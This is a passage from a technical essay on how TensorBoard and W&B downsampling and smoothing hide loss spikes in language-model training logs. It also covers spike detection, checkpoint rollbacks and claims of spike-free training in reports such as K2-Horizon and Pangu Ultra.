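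Downloading the data doesn't recover the missing points, because TensorBoard writes the exported file from the same reduced set. For this run, the file would have 1,000 rows and lack 142,000 of the logged values, though it could be mistaken for the raw data.

### Last values, random points and averages

W&B, the logging service from the first section, has three ways of reducing the number of points in a curve. The default, called full fidelity, divides the horizontal axis into buckets and finds the lowest, highest and last value in each, according to W&B's *Point aggregation*. The line connects the last values, and the lowest and highest appear only as a shaded band, which is off by default.

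The documentation lists preserving extreme values and spikes as an advantage of this mode. The band does preserve them, but the line shows a one-step spike only if the spike comes last in its bucket. The number of buckets depends on the size of the chart and the number of runs. With 1,000 buckets, each covers 143 steps, so the line has a 0.7% chance of showing the spike, the same as in TensorBoard.

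Zooming in shrinks the buckets until every logged point is visible, which works well if you already know where the spike is. An unknown spike is easier to find with the band, which appears when run grouping is on and the range is set to "Min/Max".

W&B's optional random mode plots a random sample of 1,500 points, which W&B warns sometimes leaves out outliers and spikes. With 143,000 logged steps, the sample includes a one-step spike 1.0% of the time and at least one point from a ten-step spike 10% of the time. Unlike TensorBoard's sample, this one can change each time the plot is drawn, so a spike can appear and disappear. If the samples are independent, the plot would have to be drawn 66 times for an even chance of seeing a one-step spike. A user reported this kind of behaviour in cirquit (2022), *default line plot sometimes does not show outliers even without enabled smoothing*.

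When W&B groups several runs into one curve on a chart that uses windows, it splits the axis into at most 250 buckets and averages the points in each. For a run of 143,000 steps, a bucket holds 572 points, so a one-step jump in the loss from 2.5 to 7.5 raises the average by less than 0.01. If the group has five runs and only one spikes, the rise is less than 0.002. In full-fidelity mode, W&B instead fetches up to 500 points per run for the grouped curve, or 0.35% of this log.

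| Display of 143,000 logged steps | One-step spike | Ten-step spike |
|---|---|---|
| TensorBoard, 1,000 points | On the plot 0.7% of the time | On the plot 6.8% of the time |
| W&B, random sample of 1,500 | 1.0% | 10% |
| W&B, last value in each of 1,000 buckets | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| The same with the minimum–maximum band | Always, at full height | Always, at full height |
| W&B, averages in 250 buckets, one run | Always, at 0.17% of its height | Always, at up to 1.7% of its height |

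Grouping runs hides the most detail early in training. In *Grouping runs decreases the granularity of the plots*, the user vyasnikhil96 found that grouped curves were much coarser than the individual runs, especially on a logarithmic axis, and a W&B employee attributed this to bucketing and sampling. If the 250 buckets are equally wide in steps, the first one ends at step 572, which is more than halfway along a logarithmic axis from 1 to 143,000. The low point that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia between steps 64 and 256 would fall entirely within that bucket and be averaged into a single point.

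### The same smoothing setting, a different curve

Both dashboards can also smooth the line with an exponential moving average, which flattens short spikes and delays lasting changes. W&B's *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?* states that its formula matches TensorBoard's. The code in W&B's *Smooth line plots* starts the average m at zero and updates it in the usual way, but after n points it plots

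m(n)/(1 − αⁿ),

where α is the weight of the previous smoothed value.

The division is the debiasing term. Without it, a run that starts with a loss of 10 would begin at 0.1 on a plot with α = 0.99, because the average would still consist mostly of the artificial zero. At the first point, the divisor is 0.01, which restores the value to 10. By the 500th point, the divisor is above 0.99 and has little effect.

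Starting the average at the first logged value avoids the zero but gives that value too much weight. *Tensorboard smoothing is biased to initial values* (alexirpan, 2017) reported this problem in TensorBoard. With α = 0.99, the first value still has a weight of 37% after 100 points, compared with 0.6% under the debiased formula. If the loss drops from 10 to 3 right after the first point, this method still shows 5.6 at point 100, while the debiased one shows 3.04. It could therefore make a sudden early improvement look slow.

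Debiasing also makes early spikes look taller than late ones of the same size. At the tenth point, the newest value has a weight of 10.5%, so a jump from 2.5 to 7.5 raises the smoothed curve by 0.52. At the 1,000th point, the same jump raises it by 0.05.

The order of smoothing and reducing the curve to fewer points makes a much bigger difference. If the software smooths all 143,000 values with α = 0.99 and then picks 1,000 of them for display, the curve shows 90% of a lasting change after about 229 steps. If it first reduces the curve to 1,000 points and then smooths those with the same α, reaching 90% takes about 229 points, which cover about 32,700 steps, or 23% of the run. An abrupt change in the log can then appear as a slow slope across almost a quarter of the plot.

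The two orders also affect a one-step spike differently. When smoothing comes first, the spike leaves a trace of at most 1% of its height, which fades within a few hundred steps. When smoothing comes second, the spike is usually gone before smoothing starts. In the rare cases where it survives, its trace is just as low but takes about 10,000 steps to halve.

According to W&B, its ordinary exponential average usually runs on the full history, but it runs after bucketing when the chart uses sampling, grouping, calculated expressions, a time axis or a horizontal axis whose values sometimes decrease. Switching a chart from steps to hours can therefore change the shape of the smoothed curve.

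TensorBoard smooths the curve after reducing the number of points. On the project's issue tracker, ivanstepanovftw (2024), in *Discretization and smoothing*, complained that this makes long and short runs hard to compare. In a run of 1,000 logged steps, the smoothed curve shows 90% of a lasting change within 229 steps, while in the 143,000-step run the same change takes about 32,700 steps to appear.

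The proposed remedy was a time-weighted average, in which the weight given to earlier values depends on the distance between points on the horizontal axis. In the accompanying example, seven equal readings occur within 0.006 time units. The ordinary average is 1.29 after the first reading, and the six repeats raise it to 2.09. The same repeats change the time-weighted average by only about 0.001.

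W&B smooths curves with a time-weighted average by default, but its code measures the distance between points as a share of the chart's horizontal range. A given setting therefore smooths over a fixed fraction of the axis, however many points lie in it. If two runs are equally long but one logs ten times as often, smoothing leaves a one-point spike in that run only about a tenth as tall as the same spike in the other.

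### Choosing points that keep the peaks

A program that has to reduce 143,000 values to 1,000 can use minimum–maximum selection instead of choosing values at random. This method divides the steps into buckets and keeps the lowest and highest value in each. With 1,000 points, there are 500 buckets of 286 steps, and a one-step spike appears at full height as long as it's the highest value in its bucket. However, ordinary noise also looks larger. The highest of 286 random readings is typically almost three standard deviations above the mean, so a spike smaller than that is hard to distinguish from the highest values in neighbouring buckets.

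Largest-triangle selection, usually called LTTB, keeps one point per bucket. Each candidate in the current bucket forms a triangle with the last point kept and the average of the next bucket, and LTTB keeps the candidate whose triangle has the largest area. This is the candidate furthest above or below the straight line between the other two corners, so LTTB keeps a tall spike on an otherwise flat stretch.

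LTTB can still drop the highest point of a curve. Suppose the last point it kept was a peak of 7.5 and the next bucket averages 2.5, so the line between them passes through 5.0 in the middle of the current bucket. If this bucket holds a second peak of 7.9 and an ordinary reading of 2.0, the peak is 2.9 above the line and the ordinary reading is 3.0 below it. LTTB keeps the ordinary reading and drops the peak because the ordinary reading is farther from the line.

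In *Data Point Selection for Line Chart Visualization*, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2023) compared these two methods with keeping every nth point and with M4, which keeps the first, last, lowest and highest value in each bucket. They used five signals (random noise, a heart recording, the speed of a ball, power consumption and the price of bitcoin) with 50,000 to 1 million values each. They drew each signal once with all its values and once with a reduced set, then measured how much the two images differed.

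With fewer than 1,000 points, minimum–maximum selection and LTTB came closest to the full image. M4 was third, and keeping every nth point was worst. In theory, M4 should reproduce the full image exactly with four points per column of pixels, but only if the software doesn't soften the edges of lines. All three plotting programs tested soften them by default.

They also measured how much the curve changes when a user zooms or scrolls slightly. Minimum–maximum selection was the most stable, often by a wide margin and especially at the peaks, because the points it keeps in one bucket don't depend on the other buckets. Keeping every nth point was generally the least stable method at the peaks, while LTTB was the least stable on pure noise.

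W&B's default line shows the last value in each bucket. When points are evenly spaced, this is the same as keeping every nth point, the method whose plots least resembled the full image in these results. W&B already calculates the minimum and maximum of each bucket, so users only need to switch on the band to get the better display.

Van Der Donckt and colleagues didn't test training curves or random sampling, or ask people to look for peaks in the plots. Their measures of image difference count every pixel near the line, so a method could score well even if it missed a narrow spike. Minimum–maximum selection always keeps the highest value in each bucket, so the case for using it here is stronger than the scores alone suggest.

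### Smoothing that stops before outliers vanish

Stanford DAWN's *Automatic Time Series Smoothing with ASAP* (2017) presents a method that chooses the amount of smoothing automatically. ASAP uses a plain moving average and looks for the window that makes the curve as smooth as possible, measured by the variance of the differences between neighbouring points. It accepts a window only if the smoothed curve's kurtosis is at least as high as the original's. Kurtosis measures how much outliers matter and equals

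mean of (x − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x − μ)²)²,

where μ is the mean of the curve. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In an example with processor usage, the raw curve has a kurtosis of 4.1. A moderately smoothed version with 4.3 passes, and a version with 2.8, in which the usage spikes have gone, fails.

Smoothing of this kind helps people see long deviations. In a study, 250 participants looked for an unusual period in either the raw or the smoothed plot. In data on New York taxi trips, which dropped for a week, those with the smoothed plot found the drop 28% more often and 44% faster. On four other data sets, smoothing raised accuracy by 21% on average.

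How ASAP treats a loss spike depends on the rest of the curve. Suppose a curve has 1,000 points at a loss of 2.5, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a single spike to 7.5. Its kurtosis is about 510. A two-point moving average halves that, and larger windows lower it further, so ASAP leaves the curve unsmoothed, keeping both the spike and all the noise.

Now suppose the first ten points have a loss of 10, a simple stand-in for the steep fall at the start of training. These points dominate the kurtosis, which is about 89 for the raw curve and rises to about 162 with a ten-point average. ASAP's rule now allows the ten-point window, even though averaging over it shrinks the spike to a tenth of its height. Anyone using ASAP on a training curve should therefore cut off the initial fall first.

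ASAP also reduces the curve to the resolution of the screen before it chooses a window. If it averages 143 training steps into each of 1,000 points, a one-step spike loses more than 99% of its height before ASAP calculates the kurtosis.

### What the log can restore

Everything described so far affects only the display, so plotting the complete log restores what is missing. W&B's scan_history function returns every logged value. According to Ecosyste.ms' *tensorboard*, which reproduces TensorBoard's manual, users can raise the limit of 1,000 with the samples_per_plugin option or read the full data from the event files on disk.

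The manual describes another way a spike can disappear from the plot. If a run crashes at step b and restarts from a checkpoint at an earlier step a, TensorBoard discards the values the first attempt logged after step a, provided the log contains a restart message. This prevents the curve from doubling back. But if engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint because of a loss spike, the same rule can remove the spike and leave a smooth curve from the second attempt. Users can turn this rule off with the purge_orphaned_data option.

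No display option can restore a value that the training program never logged. If the program logs the loss only every 100 steps, the 143,000-step run produces 1,430 values. These all fit into W&B's sample of 1,500, so the plot shows every logged value, but a one-step spike has a 99% chance of not being logged. Some programs instead log the average over the last 100 steps. A one-step jump of 5 then always appears, but as a rise of only 0.05.

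Some of the advice users give each other can leave spikes out of the log, not just out of the plot. To get accurate live plots, cirquit planned to reduce the sampling rate and zoom in where necessary. If that means logging less often, the plot no longer drops any points, but spikes between the logged steps are never recorded. Recovering them would require repeating the run exactly, like the retraining from a seed described in the section on BERT.

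Logging every step of a single curve takes little storage. A time, a step number and a loss take 24 bytes as plain numbers, so 143,000 entries need about 3.4 megabytes. A program that tracks thousands of quantities may have to log less often, but it can still record the lowest and highest values since the previous entry. This preserves the full height of a one-step spike and shows when it happened to within one logging interval.

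## Loss spikes in large language model training: what the published curve leaves out

When engineers restart training from an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike, TensorBoard can drop the failed attempt from the plot, as the previous section described. A published loss curve also omits that attempt if it shows only the training steps that led to the final model.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. It gives an idea of how much a published loss curve can omit, because the team counted the loss spikes in discarded attempts as well as in the steps it kept. The team also released the logs of all 58 training runs. The largest model, the flagship, had two main training phases, with 210,000 steps on one data mixture and 240,000 on another.

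### A detector that adapts to the run

A rise of 0.1 in the loss may be ordinary noise early in a run and a clear spike later. The detector in *K2-Horizon* therefore compares each loss with the recent past. It takes the median m(t) of the losses in a window that covers the latest 1% of the run, or 11,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million. It then measures how far the losses in that window typically lie from the median:

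MAD(t) = median of |y(s) − m(s)| over the steps s in the window,

z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 · MAD(t)).

Here y is the loss and MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For normally distributed noise, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so z measures how many standard deviations the loss is above its recent level. The detector flags a step if z is above 5. An episode lasts from the first flagged step until z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row, so a jagged spike usually counts as one episode.

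Medians prevent one spike from hiding the next. Suppose the loss is about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.012, and a single step in a window of 2,100 jumps to 18. The window's standard deviation rises to about 0.37, while its median and MAD hardly change. A detector based on the standard deviation would then miss any rise of less than about 1.9 until the spike had left the window.

Normally distributed noise would exceed the threshold about once in 3.5 million steps. The main runs of the six models total about 5.5 million steps, so such noise would produce one or two false alarms. Real losses may well produce more, because some batches are much harder than others.

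The detector can miss a loss that stays high after a jump. Once more than half of the window is at the new level, the median moves there too and z falls back towards zero. *EnergyCal* (2026), a comparison of methods for updating a network's weights, uses a different adaptive detector and warns that it can miss persistently high loss. The paper therefore also reports the highest training loss after the warm-up and the final loss on held-out text. It also sums how far the loss was above the rolling median at all flagged steps, so a jump to 18 adds much more to the total than a jump to 1.07.

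The choice of threshold matters most when spikes are small. After the two main phases, the K2 Team continued to train the flagship on longer texts, and the detector found 12 episodes in that part of training. Ten of them peaked at a z between 5.0 and 5.8, so a threshold of 6 would have reduced the count to two.

### Spikes in six models

The table gives the counts for the main runs. "Kept" episodes are part of the final model's training history, and "discarded" ones occurred in attempts the team abandoned. A rollback returns training to a point more than 250 steps earlier, 250 steps being the usual distance between checkpoints.

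| Model or phase | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Share discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 9% | 5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 |
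| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 |

Leaving out the discarded attempts makes the flagship's two phases look more alike. The first phase had 40 kept episodes per 100,000 steps of the final history, and the second had 30. Including the discarded episodes raises these rates to 127 and 45. The higher rates count repeated failures at the same point separately, so they reflect how much trouble the engineers had, not how many distinct points in training were unstable.

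The kept curve is nearly complete for the smaller models, except the one with 7 billion parameters. That model's largest rollback discarded 22,124 steps, or about 441 billion tokens, more than a Pythia model's whole training run. A curve of only the kept steps would not show this.

Spikes also continued late into training. Only half of the 977 kept episodes fell in the first 40% of a run, so recording more often at the start, which suits early learning, would not be enough to catch them. In the 0.9-billion model, however, 91% of episodes, kept or discarded, fell in the first 40%. The K2 Team suspects that the model's falling learning rate suppressed later spikes, since the other models trained at a constant rate after the warm-up.

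The team also tested whether the gradient norm could predict a spike, and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before one. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the norm during those steps was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a spike in the first phase and 1.8 times in the second. The norm between 11 and 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve the prediction. Logging every 100 steps would capture one of the last ten steps before only about one spike in ten, and even that reading might already be part of the spike.

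### What rewinding removes

During the flagship's training, a separate program checked the loss of every step at 30-minute intervals. If ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, the program rolled training back to the last checkpoint before those ten steps. Engineers could also roll it back further. The program or the engineers rolled training back 40 times over the two phases, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike episode.

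This rule removes long spikes from the final history and leaves short ones. A jump that lasts three steps can't meet the condition of ten high losses in a row, however large it is. Half of the kept episodes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. Someone who studied only the kept curve could conclude that the flagship's spikes were nearly always brief, when the engineers had removed many of the longer ones.

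One long spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still elevated when the attempt ended at step 84,547. The run resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not rise on the second pass through the same steps. The spike lasted at least about 430 steps, but because the run was rewound, it is unknown whether or when the loss would have recovered on its own.

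The program's fixed limits would catch a loss that jumps and stays high, which the z-score eventually stops flagging. But they work only while the usual loss stays in the same range. Over the second phase, which used different data, the average loss fell from 1.10 to 0.98. At those levels, ordinary training would often meet the first condition, and a single loss above 1.2 could set off a rewind. *K2-Horizon* notes that engineers have to adjust the limits when the usual loss changes.

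### More than forty restarts from one checkpoint

Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the flagship model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and soon spiked again. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between that step and step 199,542.

After going back to step 196,000, the run passed the difficult point without a spike, and so did four later restarts at step 199,500. But spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and it got past the last of these spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000. The K2 Team had deliberately set no limit on such repeats, because engineers can take repeated failure at one point as a sign that the checkpoint itself may be at fault.

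If each of those forty restarts followed a new spike, this one point accounts for more than a fifth of the 184 discarded episodes in the phase. The kept curve would still omit 69% of all episodes, but that figure would be a poor estimate of the share of separate unstable points it hides.

The kept curve passes step 199,555 without a spike because it follows an attempt that succeeded. This is selection, much like training several seeds and publishing the best one. The five failures in six attempts are better evidence of how the recipe usually behaves at this point.

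The failures also suggest that something was already wrong with the weights or the optimizer state at step 199,500, although the loss there looked normal. If the later attempts used the same batches, the data alone can't have caused the spike. Even a complete record of the loss would not have shown the problem until about 40 steps later.

### What smoothing does to a one-step spike

*K2-Horizon* also reports a spike that lasted a single step. In the flagship's first phase, the loss rose from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, and training continued unaffected. The rise of 0.18 was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, so the usual fluctuation was about 0.012.

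On a curve smoothed by an exponential moving average with α = 0.99, the spike is a rise of only 0.0018. If the noise is independent from step to step, smoothing also reduces its standard deviation from 0.012 to about 0.00085, so the spike rises about two standard deviations above the baseline. The smoothed noise alone gets that high at about 1.7% of steps, or some 3,600 of the phase's 210,000, so nobody could pick out the spike. If high losses tend to follow one another, smoothing removes less of the noise and the spike is even harder to find.

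A one-step spike needs a z of about 35 in the raw data to stand five noise widths above the baseline after smoothing. The median kept episode in the first phase peaked at a z of about 17. The largest peaked at about 950, which would be obvious even after smoothing.

The range of the vertical axis can hide the spike even without smoothing. A model that gives equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in the flagship's vocabulary has a loss of about 12.4. On a plot 500 pixels tall that covers losses from 0 to 12.5, the raw spike is 7 pixels tall and the smoothed spike is less than a tenth of a pixel tall.

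Long spikes are much harder to smooth away than short ones. The table compares the one-step spike with the long one that began at step 84,114, as it would have looked if the K2 Team had kept that attempt.

| Display | One-step spike, 0.89 to 1.07 | Long spike, above 2 for 151 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Peak at 1.07 | Peak at 5.4 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.99 | Rises by 0.0018 | Reaches at least 1.76 |
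| Every 100th step | Visible 1% of the time | At least one point above 2 |
| Running median over 201 steps | Practically gone | Rises above 2 |

Smoothing hides short spikes, and dropping abandoned attempts hides long ones. The detector counted 267 episodes in one phase, but a smoothed curve of the kept steps might show only the tallest of those that remained.

The K2 Team's figures include both a thinned loss curve and a smoothed one. To compare the shape of four models' loss curves, the team plots every 100th kept step and states that it applied no smoothing. One of the four is the 7-billion model, which had 403 kept episodes. If these typically lasted four steps, about 16 of them would have a point on the plot. Another figure, which shows the change from the first phase to the second, draws a running median over 201 steps on top of the loss at every step, so readers can see both the level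 and the spikes.

### When a missing spike matters

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, divides loss spikes into two kinds. Narrow spikes last only a few steps and have very little effect on the model's performance. Wide spikes last longer and can seriously damage performance, sometimes lowering benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing. The Ling Team does not say how many steps make a spike wide. It reports the difference as an observation from training and did not run an experiment to isolate the effect of width.

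By this account, hiding a narrow spike through smoothing matters little to a reader who only wants to judge the finished model. Omitting an abandoned attempt matters even less, because the final weights did not come from it. A wide spike in the training that produced those weights would be the worst to miss, but ordinary smoothing still shows most of it.

Someone who wants to reuse the training recipe needs to see the abandoned attempts, which show how often the loss diverged, how much computation was wasted and whether an engineer had to step in. Researchers who study instability also need to see the narrow spikes, since a narrow spike in one run may have the same cause as a wide one in another. If the history leaves out the worst of the wide spikes, these researchers can't measure how much damage wide spikes usually do.

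*Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's report on a language model with 135 billion parameters, warns that loss spikes can do irreparable damage. The Pangu Team compared two models with 13 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. One used a standard method of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range, and its loss had significant spikes. The other used the team's new method, and its loss curve was much smoother. The second model scored higher on all four tests, for example 0.45 against 0.42 on a collection of English benchmarks.

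The Pangu Team concludes that preventing spikes is crucial for performance. But the two models had different architectures, and the new method might have raised the scores even if neither run had spiked. A better test would start two copies from the same checkpoint, let one spike while preventing the spike in the other, and compare them after equal training. The flagship's restarts come close to this test, but the engineers stopped the attempts that spiked.

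When the Ling Team's software detects a spike, it instead skips that update of the weights and puts the data back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate for the affected step. Skipping the update keeps a bad batch from changing the weights and doesn't require rewinding the run, so the run has only one history of steps. What the curve shows then depends on whether the program still logs the loss of a skipped batch.

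### Claims of no spikes

*Pangu Ultra* reports that no loss spikes occurred during pre-training. Its evidence is a plot of the loss over all of pre-training, with one segment for each stage. Neither the caption nor the accompanying text states whether the curve is smoothed, how many of the training steps it includes, or whether the run was ever restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

Pre-training took about 1.7 million steps, judging by the batch sizes and token counts. If the figure showed 1,000 evenly spaced losses, a one-step spike would have a 0.06% chance of appearing. If it showed every loss without smoothing, any spike well above the noise would leave at least a thin vertical line, and a clean curve would be good evidence that the kept steps had none. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't tell which of these two kinds of evidence supports it.

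As it stands, the figure supports only the narrower claim that no long, large rise in the loss remained in the published history. The Ling Team claims less from the start, reporting only that it observed no wide spikes while training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It says elsewhere that eliminating spikes completely is difficult, so the run could still have had many narrow spikes.

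A claim of zero spikes also needs a definition of a spike. At the flagship's noise level in the one-step example, a rise of 0.06 gives a z of 5. On a plot that covers several units of loss, such a rise can be smaller than the thickness of the plotted line. A team checking the plot by eye could honestly report no spikes in a run where a team using the detector reports dozens.

A good summary of a run's stability would state the rule for counting spikes, give separate spike counts for kept and discarded steps, and report how often and how far the run was rolled back. *K2-Horizon* provides all of this and releases the logs, so readers can apply a different threshold. The full log is more reliable for this than the standard charts on W&B, which hosts the data, because those charts can leave out short spikes.

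### Scores that fall without a loss spike

The same models also had sudden drops in ability that did not show up in the loss. After its main run, the 3.7-billion-parameter model continued training on longer texts and more carefully chosen data. At 20,000 steps into this stage, its score had fallen by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop. The K2 Team reports no corresponding loss spike.

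The flagship model's scores on a programming test and a set of difficult reasoning tasks showed similar drops during its last stage of training on long texts. These scores had also recovered by the next evaluation, without a noticeable change in the loss.

The plot for the 3.7-billion-parameter model shows the loss only at the checkpoints where the team also tested the model, so it could miss a spike between them. The released log covers the steps in between, so it can be used to rule one out.

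It is harder to tell how long the drop lasted. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. If the neighbouring tests were 5,000 steps away on each side, the scores could have been low for almost 10,000 steps or for just a few. A faulty evaluation or a damaged file, like the one in Pythia, could also produce a single low reading. Retesting the checkpoint would help detect an evaluation error. The deleted checkpoints would have shown how the scores fell and recovered.
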